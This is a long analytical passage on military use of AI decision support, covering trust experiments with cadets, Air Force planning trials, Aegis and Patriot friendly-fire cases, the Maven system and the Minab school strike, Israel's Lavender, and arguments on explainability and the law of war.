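Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may have helped the cadets, though they accept that their study cannot prove it. The cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI. They were also more sceptical that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed with that claim, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

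The study did not train anyone or test the cadets before and after a course, so it cannot separate the effect of attending West Point from the kind of people who go there. The civilians took part before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets two and a half years after. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, since the aircraft task had not changed and the average person still knows little about AI. They accept that the extra years of exposure to AI explain some of the cadets' greater familiarity with it. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, with women making up 28 percent of the cadets and 57 percent of the civilians.

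The cadets' skill at the task is another possible explanation. When a person and an adviser disagree about a question with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated, the person should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right. If everyone believed the AI was right 70 percent of the time, a cadet who expected to be right 77 percent of the time should have kept their first answer, while a civilian who expected to be right 52 percent of the time should have switched. Both would have responded sensibly to the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, but the civilian would have followed more of its wrong advice.

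The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. This is evidence that skill does not fully explain the difference, but five practice questions measure skill only roughly. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case that the cadets' AI education protected them. The larger 2022 study found a more complicated relationship between experience with AI and over-reliance on it. Kahn and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are especially overconfident.

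The cadets paid more attention than the young civilians to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested. The cadets reportedly changed their answers at a rate of 0.085 when the adviser was described as well tested and 0.046 when it was described as still in testing. For the civilians, the two rates were almost the same (0.117 and 0.114). The cadets hardly distinguished between AI (0.065) and human advisers (0.061).

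The rates of 8.5 and 4.6 percent look too low. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of all rounds with advice, which is higher than both rates and so can't be their average. Each rate therefore seems to be a share of all rounds with advice, although each kind of adviser appeared in only half of them. Cadets probably changed their answer about 17 percent of the time with a well-tested adviser and 9 percent with the other. This correction doesn't affect the comparison between the two advisers.

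Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers told them, but the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. Both kinds of adviser were correct about half the time, no better than a coin toss, so the cadets would have lost nothing by ignoring them. A statement on a soldier's tablet that developers had thoroughly tested the adviser might therefore strongly influence well-trained users, whether or not the testing had been any good.

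The study did not test the effect of explanations, because the advisers gave no reasons for their advice. It also tested only whether people acted on wrong advice, not whether they would miss something when the AI gave no advice. The cadets may also be unusual even among soldiers. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

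### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has tested AI with working operators in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second trial, in July 2025, teams chose weapons to use against targets. In the third, in September, they planned whole courses of action, such as how to carry out an airstrike or where to send aircraft after an attack on their base. American, Canadian and British personnel took part in the third trial. Six companies and one military team supplied software for each of these two trials.

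| | Choosing a weapon (July 2025) | Planning a course of action (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time taken by people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by AI | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Quality of people's plans | Similar to the AI's overall | 48% workable |
| Quality of the AI's plans | Similar to people's overall; 70% valid in one case | 97% workable for the best tool |

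The two main accounts of the July trial differ in tone and in some of their numbers. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the machines generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials, said the software produced ten options and people produced three. The figures may cover different periods, such as a whole hour and a single problem. Claude also said that some of the software's options were unworkable. For example, it could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

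More options are useful only if somebody can tell the good ones from the bad. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 12 seconds each, a person would need 20 hours to review 6,000 solutions. If 70 percent were valid, the other 1,800 would be wrong. In practice, software would have to rank or filter the solutions first, and operators would then rely on its judgment of the ones they never saw.

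The September result looks much better for AI, but it compares the best tool with typical human performance. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives no success rates for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, described several further reasons for caution to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

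- The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
- People and machines received about 20 pages of material in advance, and people forgot some of it.
- The company with the best tool had put a lot of work into converting this material into a form its software could use.
- The trial used unclassified substitutes for the networks and performance data that operators normally work with.

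Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Planning courses of action is only one of the 13 steps his team identifies in producing a plan people can carry out.

The organizers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in September. However, the simulation did not fully include the weather, and staff instead manually announced effects such as closed airfields. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether the software had stopped making mistakes like recommending an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

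The Air Force mostly evaluated its own programme. The team developing its battle management system led the trials, and the team's director announced the main results. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork at the July trial. The official account of that trial concludes that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre of them, but it includes no workload figures.

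In 2026 the Air Force moved on to combining several tools. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a two-week trial in Las Vegas called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the trial showed AI could significantly improve command and control. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force saw faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports another trial in September.

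These trials are good evidence that software can produce plans much faster than people can, but much weaker evidence about how well operators judge when to rely on it, because the published results do not show how many bad plans operators accepted or how many good ones they rejected. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software because its plans were a good starting point, though some were only "about 80% solutions". That trust seems reasonable, but its effect on the final plans depends on whether operators fixed the other 20 percent.

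### Why the studies disagree about trust

The Israeli personnel were warier of AI than of human officers, the cadets treated the two about equally, and some of the Air Force operators grew to trust AI as they used it. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured preference for human sources, changes of answer and workable plans, which are not interchangeable measures of trust.

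It also matters that the cadets answered before they saw the advice, because people tend to stick with an answer they have already given. In the experiment with imaginary sick aliens, answering first also made people follow bad advice less often. The Israeli personnel, like the soldier with the tablet, judged a strike that somebody else had proposed. People using a system that shows its label first may therefore follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

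In the strike scenarios, anyone who was unsure could refuse, and a refusal killed no civilians. The cadets had no such safe option, since mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy, or the reverse, could be disastrous. Distrust of AI leads to fewer approvals when people can refuse. If the tablet treated silence as consent, a doubtful soldier who hesitated for 12 seconds would approve the attack.

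People's confidence in their own skill probably also affects how they respond to AI advice. Hood found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. An intelligence officer might distrust the same system that a newly trained soldier follows too readily, and a single figure for how much "the military" trusts AI would obscure that difference.

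### What a survey can show without live consequences

Because these surveys give similar people the same task and change only the description of the adviser, researchers can be fairly confident that the description caused any difference in the answers. They could not isolate one cause this way in a real battle, where the targets, the pressure and the information would all change together. The cadets' response to the description of the adviser's testing is more convincing than the comparison between cadets and civilians, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random but could not randomly choose who attended West Point.

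It is much harder to estimate how often soldiers would make each mistake in combat. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course for completing the survey, which took about 12 minutes. People might be more careless in a survey because nobody can die, or more careful because refusing a strike does not leave their own unit exposed. A reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

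Real danger can make people less willing to use AI. The War Zone describes earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. But he feared for his own life, while an officer who approves strikes from a safe headquarters may be under more pressure to work quickly than to refuse.

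Short surveys also miss the effects of habit. People are most likely to stop checking an aid that is nearly always right, and that habit is hard to create in a 12-minute survey. The cadets saw ten aircraft, and the AI was wrong about half the time.

Repeated trials like the Air Force's could fill part of this gap, since their operators work with the software for days. The organizers could slip in a few plans they know are unworkable, early and late in the trial, and count how many the operators approve. If they showed the software's reasons to only half the operators, they could also learn whether explanations help experienced people catch the bad plans.

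## What has the use of these systems in war shown?

Researchers can't plant known errors in a war as they can in an experiment, but investigators can sometimes reconstruct what a system showed its crew and what the crew did next. Two of the best-documented cases are older than modern AI. They involve the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, air defence systems that can identify aircraft and fire at them automatically.

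### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The crew had 3 minutes and 45 seconds to assess the aircraft during the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. They mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

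The official investigation found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data, as Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing*. The data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The airliner was also transmitting the correct civilian identification code, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

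This may have happened because the crew never understood the system's output, although it looks like algorithm aversion. Aegis displayed the aircraft's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling. An operator who read 9,000 feet and then 10,000 feet had to remember both numbers and subtract one from the other during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for displaying the rate of change. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software specification in a single meeting of a few hours.

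The crew may also have looked at data for the wrong aircraft. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American plane that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate data showing a different plane descending. A faithful explanation of that data would not have corrected the mistake, though an alert that the number had changed might have.

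The Navy and Congress put more weight on expectation, concluding that the crew, primed for an attack, had unconsciously misread evidence that did not fit one. Later analyses blamed information overload and awkward displays instead. The two accounts are compatible, since operators are more likely to rely on expectation when a display is awkward. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and test operators psychologically.

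Patriot crews in Iraq made the opposite error in 2003. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. About a week later, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. A Pentagon task force later found that Patriot's technology for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, and that the problem had already appeared in training exercises.

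CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that in some of these incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, which required a person's approval to fire, and a human operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified aircraft. According to Breaking Defense, an Army battery shot down the F/A-18 even after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control.

In the first 30 days of the war, the crews also faced nine missile attacks that Patriot might have countered, amid 41,000 friendly flights, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights. Breaking Defense counts only 11 Patriot launches, so 18 percent of them destroyed a friendly aircraft. As on the hypothetical road where only one vehicle in 20 was hostile, mistakes that were rare relative to all traffic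 made up a large share of the launches.

### Two ways to divide the work

Aegis and Patriot give their crews very similar options. Either system can leave identification to people, identify aircraft itself and wait for a person to fire, or do everything unless a person stops it. CSET argues that the Navy and the Army used these options very differently.

| | Navy with Aegis | Army with Patriot |
| --- | --- | --- |
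| Usual practice | Several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, even when the system could do it | Automatic engagement is the default, according to 2002 guidance |
| Training | A 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty | Critics said it relied on "rote drills" and neglected judgement |
| What went wrong | The crew misjudged an aircraft despite accurate data | Crews accepted wrong identifications |

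The Army chose its default because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. The Army kept the default in a later war in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles.

A crew that distrusts its equipment is not necessarily slower to fire. Under the Navy's manual, sailors who were short of time and could not get the correct identification response had to assume the contact was an enemy.

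CSET concludes that an organization can bias its people towards the machine or towards human judgement, and that either choice carries risks. That seems right, but the comparison can't show which choice is safer. The Navy's manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is only indirect evidence of how that crew had trained. The two systems also faced different threats. The clearest lesson for designers is that both services put equipment into combat with faults that an engineer or an exercise had already revealed.

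### What Maven does

By 2026 the best-known American system for finding targets was the Maven Smart System, made by the technology company Palantir and built on Project Maven, the Pentagon's object-recognition software. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack and with what munitions.

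Maven can also suggest and rank targets, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarize documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging items in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September.

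Human commanders approve the strikes. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg. By this account, Maven is a decision support system. But a commander who receives a finished proposal sees the facts that the software and staff included, and has to look elsewhere for what they left out.

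Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that in 2022 a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, had not gone especially well. Operators and software engineers then developed Maven together, which lends some support to designing such systems with their users.

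The figure measures labour, not accuracy. It compares operations 19 years apart, so other changes in technology and procedure may account for part of the reduction. If the 20 people handled as many targets as the 2,000 had, each was responsible for 100 times as many. Some of the work eliminated was probably copying data between systems, and losing that does no harm. Some of it may have been checking, but the published comparison does not show how much.

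### A target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. Harper reports 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every 253 seconds.

These figures are rates of strikes, not the time somebody spent on each target. Many teams can review targets at the same time, so the review of each target can take longer than the average interval between strikes. If *n* teams work around the clock for a day on 1,000 targets, each target gets an average of *n* × 86.4 seconds of a team's time.

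| Teams working at once (invented) | Review time per target |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours |

Much of the review happens before the first strike. Albergotti's sources describe a list of fixed targets in Iran that the military compiled over decades and its lawyers scrutinized. People then review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. A missile could therefore hit a building 86 seconds after the previous strike even though an analyst first studied the site years earlier.

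The military would need about 42 teams working around the clock to give each of 1,000 targets a fresh hour of review within a day. It has not published how many teams it had. Targets that appear during a war, such as a moving missile launcher, cannot have been studied for years beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, but gave no figure.

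### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 people, including 120 children. But Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New York Times (2026) reported that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the building a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

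Press reports also describe warnings that failed to stop the strike. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note, but nobody saw it because the military's systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. The New Arab describes a report that officials ignored intelligence warnings. Better links between databases might have delivered the analyst's note, but they would not make anyone act on a warning they had already read.

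Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile and check target lists. They also thought software could have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven all contributed. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* summarizes that report, but its headline goes further and attributes the strike to Palantir's AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir and Bloomberg's sources could both be right, because people can rely too much on software that is working as designed.

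Other decisions may also have mattered. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm, which had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published its findings by 26 November, despite demands from lawmakers reported in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The commander of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but as of September the military had not officially accepted responsibility. Everything public about the causes therefore comes from leaks, unnamed sources and outside analysis. The Vincennes case is a reason to treat early accounts cautiously. The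 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first said the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor, but the investigation found it had been climbing inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

### A faithful reason from old data

No public account shows what reasons, if any, appeared on a screen before the Minab strike. Suppose a system had recommended the building with the explanation "Listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, inside a known compound". That explanation could have been faithful to the system's reasoning without showing that both facts were about ten years out of date, like the reason based on an outdated depot entry in the tablet example.

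A more detailed explanation of the same kind could have made things worse. If three databases had copied the agency's label, the screen might have listed three sources that agreed only because they all repeated one old judgement.

A reviewer needed to know when somebody had last confirmed what the building was. A label such as "Latest image used: 2013" would have been a good reason to look again. The date shown has to be the date of the evidence, because a record copied into a new database in 2025 would otherwise appear to be a year old. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can already flag how recent their data are and prompt further checks. If so, the hard part may be getting people to turn the warnings on and take them seriously during a large attack.

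After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, it can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened its final reviews. These changes address the reported failure much more directly than a fuller explanation of each recommendation would. But Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. An analyst who spots an outdated entry has to get someone else to correct it, which the analyst in 2019 apparently failed to do.

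### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's best-known targeting systems in Gaza are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from journalists' interviews with intelligence personnel.

The most detailed account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and based on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

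The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender is, but less on how people used it, because an officer under pressure could spend only 20 seconds on an independent examination that the rules required. The testimony of a few anonymous officers cannot establish how common such short reviews were, and the military's statement gave no review times or error rates that would settle the question.

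The 20 seconds, unlike the 86 seconds in Iran, is a claim about how long one person spent reviewing a target. If true, it is also more worrying, because checking the person's sex would miss every man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. The check would catch a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman, since the officers assumed that the militants were men. With an error rate of ten percent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to examine other evidence.

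The Israeli personnel in the replica experiment were more wary of AI than of human officers, which conflicts with accounts of officers approving whatever a machine proposes. But they were answering a survey, without a queue of targets or a superior asking for more.

### What the cases leave open

The public evidence does not show whether the children in Minab would have survived if the military had not used AI. Planners could have received the same outdated label on paper. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and the United States blamed outdated maps and databases that did not reflect the embassy's move to a new building. But without AI, staff might have worked more slowly and not reached the Minab building on the first day, and somebody might have noticed the school before the second.

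No one can tell whether a better explanation would have changed the decision. A reviewer who saw the date might have gone back to the satellite images, or might have moved on to the next target.

AI's contribution is easier to isolate in an earlier strike. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Without the software, the vehicle might well have driven past unnoticed. If the survivor's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and the mistake was to treat it as hostile, so an explanation of how Maven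 had recognized the vehicle would not have helped.

Comparisons of whole campaigns are also hard to interpret. Shabibi reports that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. These findings count against promises that AI would make strikes safer, but they do not show that AI caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

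Public accounts are also much more likely to cover a disaster than a correct decision. Researchers cannot judge how well people use Maven without counts of the good and bad recommendations those people accepted. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, which leaves a military unable to tell whether its AI is making things better or worse.

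### Faster targeting without more mistakes

Even a system that never misidentified a target could increase the harm to civilians. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, points out that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armies have left many lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the staff to find and study them all. Software that finds targets faster removes the staffing limit. Destruction could then be far greater even if every strike were lawful, since the law allows some civilian harm in an attack on a military target.

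Suppose an army makes 100 lawful strikes that kill an average of two civilians each, for a total of 200 deaths. With AI, it chooses its weapons and timing better and halves the average to one, but it makes 1,000 strikes, so the total rises to 1,000 deaths. If the number of strikes grows tenfold, the average harm has to fall by 90 percent to keep the total the same. An accurate report of fewer civilian deaths per strike could therefore give a misleading impression of the war.

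Fast targeting might reduce the total if it ended wars sooner, but the Iran war offers little support for this hope. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the military had mostly run out of listed targets, yet the fighting was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the rule on civilian harm for strikes that use AI, for example by presuming a strike unlawful if the expected harm exceeds a fixed limit, or by allowing such harm only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets are hard to define, and that a defender might exploit the rule by placing more of its forces among civilians. It is also uncertain how much AI adds to the destruction in the most bitter wars, because a state intent on striking everything it lawfully can might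 do nearly as much damage without AI if it had enough staff.

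## Who needs an explanation: the operator, the commander, the tester or the investigator?

An explanation that a soldier has no time to check may still help an engineer find a fault, or an officer investigate a strike like the one in Minab. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly help designers and those who look for faults. He thinks they help people using a weapon in combat far less, and may even make its use more dangerous.

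### Wood's argument

Wood points out that many autonomous weapons already in service contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and the guns that defend ships against missiles pick out threats mainly by speed and heading. Their operators know what triggers them, so they need no further explanation. Other systems use opaque AI, but for tasks in which Wood expects few targeting mistakes, such as flying a fighter in a dogfight. That expectation seems right for manoeuvring against a known enemy but is less convincing for deciding which aircraft are enemies, a task the Patriot air-defence system got wrong in 2003.

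Newer weapons also weaken this premise. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares two Israeli munitions. Harpy circles over an area and attacks radars whose signals match a library of hostile ones, so it responds to the feature that makes the radar a target. SPICE-250 uses deep learning to recognize targets in camera images. Such a system, like the hypothetical soldier's tablet, relies on visual features that usually accompany a real target but do not make it one.

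Wood's next premise is that operators need to predict what a system will do, but often don't need to know why. Operators who send a drone to map a network of tunnels cannot know which way it will turn, because they do not know the tunnels, and the same would be true if they sent a soldier. Operators need to know how the drone tends to behave in each kind of situation, and training can teach them this without teaching them to program.

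He argues that if nobody supervises a weapon after launch, nobody can read its explanations in time to act on them. A list of possible explanations provided before launch would either be too long to use or leave out the combination of angle, light and temperature that the weapon meets. If somebody does supervise the weapon, a short explanation may omit the cause of a mistake, and a full one may take too long to read.

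Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites two heat maps that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published for one photograph of a dog. One explains why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a transverse flute, but they look almost the same.

Engineers have the time to investigate such oddities and can retrain the model, so Wood recommends explanations for them without reservation. But he is too dismissive of how explanations could help operators before a mission. Testers who discover that a model depends on tubes at the rear of a vehicle can tell them so in one sentence, without listing every situation soldiers might meet.

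Finally, Wood warns that explanations could make a system seem safer than it is. Commanders might assume that anyone trained on one self-explaining system can use another, or that someone who reads the explanations carefully needs little experience with the system. Explainability would become a "check box" for permission to deploy. The experiments on explanations have not tested whether armed forces would behave this way. However, participants in the experiment by Loft and colleagues checked advice less often when the display was more transparent, which offers some support for the warning at the level of individuals.

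### Can a soldier know a machine as a handler knows a dog?

Wood wants armed forces to rely on close, long-term teaming instead, modelled on combat dogs and their handlers. A handler cannot read a dog's mind, but knows from experience when it will behave, when it will misbehave and when it might do something odd.

Wood illustrates this with his own dog, Buddy, whose sniffing he sorts into six kinds, from general curiosity to the search for food he knows is nearby. Telling a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows there is food would not help much, because the stranger does not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might understand dogs' motives better than the handler does and still be worse at predicting Buddy's behaviour.

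Wood accepts that animals and machines differ in many ways, but one difference is a serious problem for his argument. A learned model can fail without warning, in a way its handler has never seen. A nervous dog often looks nervous, but the tablet can show the same 0.9 for a rocket launcher and for a tractor carrying pipes.

Experience is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose a model makes a certain dangerous mistake on one mission in 100. The chance that a soldier completes 50 missions without seeing it is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. Most soldiers with that much experience would therefore feel they knew the system well without knowing it could make this mistake.

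Machines have an advantage over dogs because every tablet can run the same model. If 100 soldiers each carry out 50 missions, together they should meet the mistake about 50 times. A shared record of errors could teach a new soldier more than years of personal experience. However, an update can change every tablet overnight, and much of what soldiers have learned may no longer apply.

An enemy can also cause new failures on purpose. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, describes how armed forces can use generative AI to produce false radar, heat and sound signatures designed to fool other machines. A soldier who has used the tablet only on quiet roads has not seen how it behaves under such an attack.

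The StarCraft experiment by Druce and colleagues is some evidence against relying on familiarity alone, because players did not improve significantly without explanations. But the players had far less time with their AI partner than a handler has with a dog.

There may not be enough handlers either. Wood wants a dedicated handler for each system or small group of linked systems, but the US Army has been planning combat vehicles with fewer than one soldier per system.

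The story of Buddy also shows that familiarity and explanation are hard to separate. Wood can tell when Buddy is sniffing because the dog knows there is food nearby, and he says this reason matters because he then has to put Buddy on the leash at once. That is an explanation, though Wood got it from years of watching the dog and not from a screen.

### What commanders have to know under the law of war

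Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, makes the opposing case in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He argues that an unexplained recommendation makes three legal duties hard to carry out:

- **Distinction.** Commanders must tell military targets from civilians. When a civilian may be taking part in the fighting, they have to make an honest judgement from the available facts, which is difficult if they do not know the facts behind the recommendation.
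- **Proportionality.** Commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, which changes as the battle and the plan change. If software does the weighing, they may not know what value it gave to either.
- **Precautions.** Commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target. They can hardly do so without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the software weighed it.

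Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand. It adds that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse. If so, commanders who chose a 12-second limit for convenience could not use it to excuse a failure to check a target.

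These arguments leave open whether the law requires an account of how the model works, the evidence behind its recommendation, or only a reasonable basis for belief. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) note that the law of war does not explicitly ban opaque AI. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one already assessed. None of these requires an account of the model's calculations.

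In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was effectively contributing to military action. Countries differ on how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond speculation. Sari thinks the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the risk of a mistake.

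The Norwegian standard shows why evidence matters more than an account of the calculation. On the road where only 32 in 100 alerts are correct, the highlighted patch raised the chance that a label was right to 35 percent, which is still below one half. Now suppose a second sensor confirms 90 percent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly confirms 20 percent of the harmless ones, and its errors have nothing to do with the model's. After a confirmation, the chance is

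(0.32 × 0.90) / (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.20) = 0.288 / 0.424 = 0.68.

That is more likely than not, though it may fall short of reasonable certainty.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, makes a similar distinction. An operator probably cannot retrace a complex classification in the time available, but can look at the same data and ask "Does this look right?", or check something the software has not used. Wolf thinks both can help, but an additional check is useful only if it separates targets from civilians. Checking that a suspect is male, as officers reportedly did with Lavender, provides new information but does little to protect civilians.

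Commanders do sometimes need to know what a model relies on. Lavender reportedly used frequent changes of phone and address, among other clues, to identify members of an armed group. Bombing forces many civilians to move, so a commander who knew about these clues, and didn't just see a rating from 1 to 100, could suspect that they had become less reliable. The commander would need a list of the clues and some idea of their weight, which is much less than a full account of the model.

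The law therefore seems best read as requiring an attacker to have a reasonable belief, supported by evidence about the target and about the reliability of whatever produced the recommendation. People need to know how the model works when they cannot judge its reliability otherwise. This reading can also separate the soldier's responsibility from that of others. A soldier who sees a score of 0.9 and has no reason to doubt it might reasonably believe the label, while people who knew the score was misleading on such roads and gave no warning might have failed in their own duty.

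### Do Wood and the lawyers disagree?

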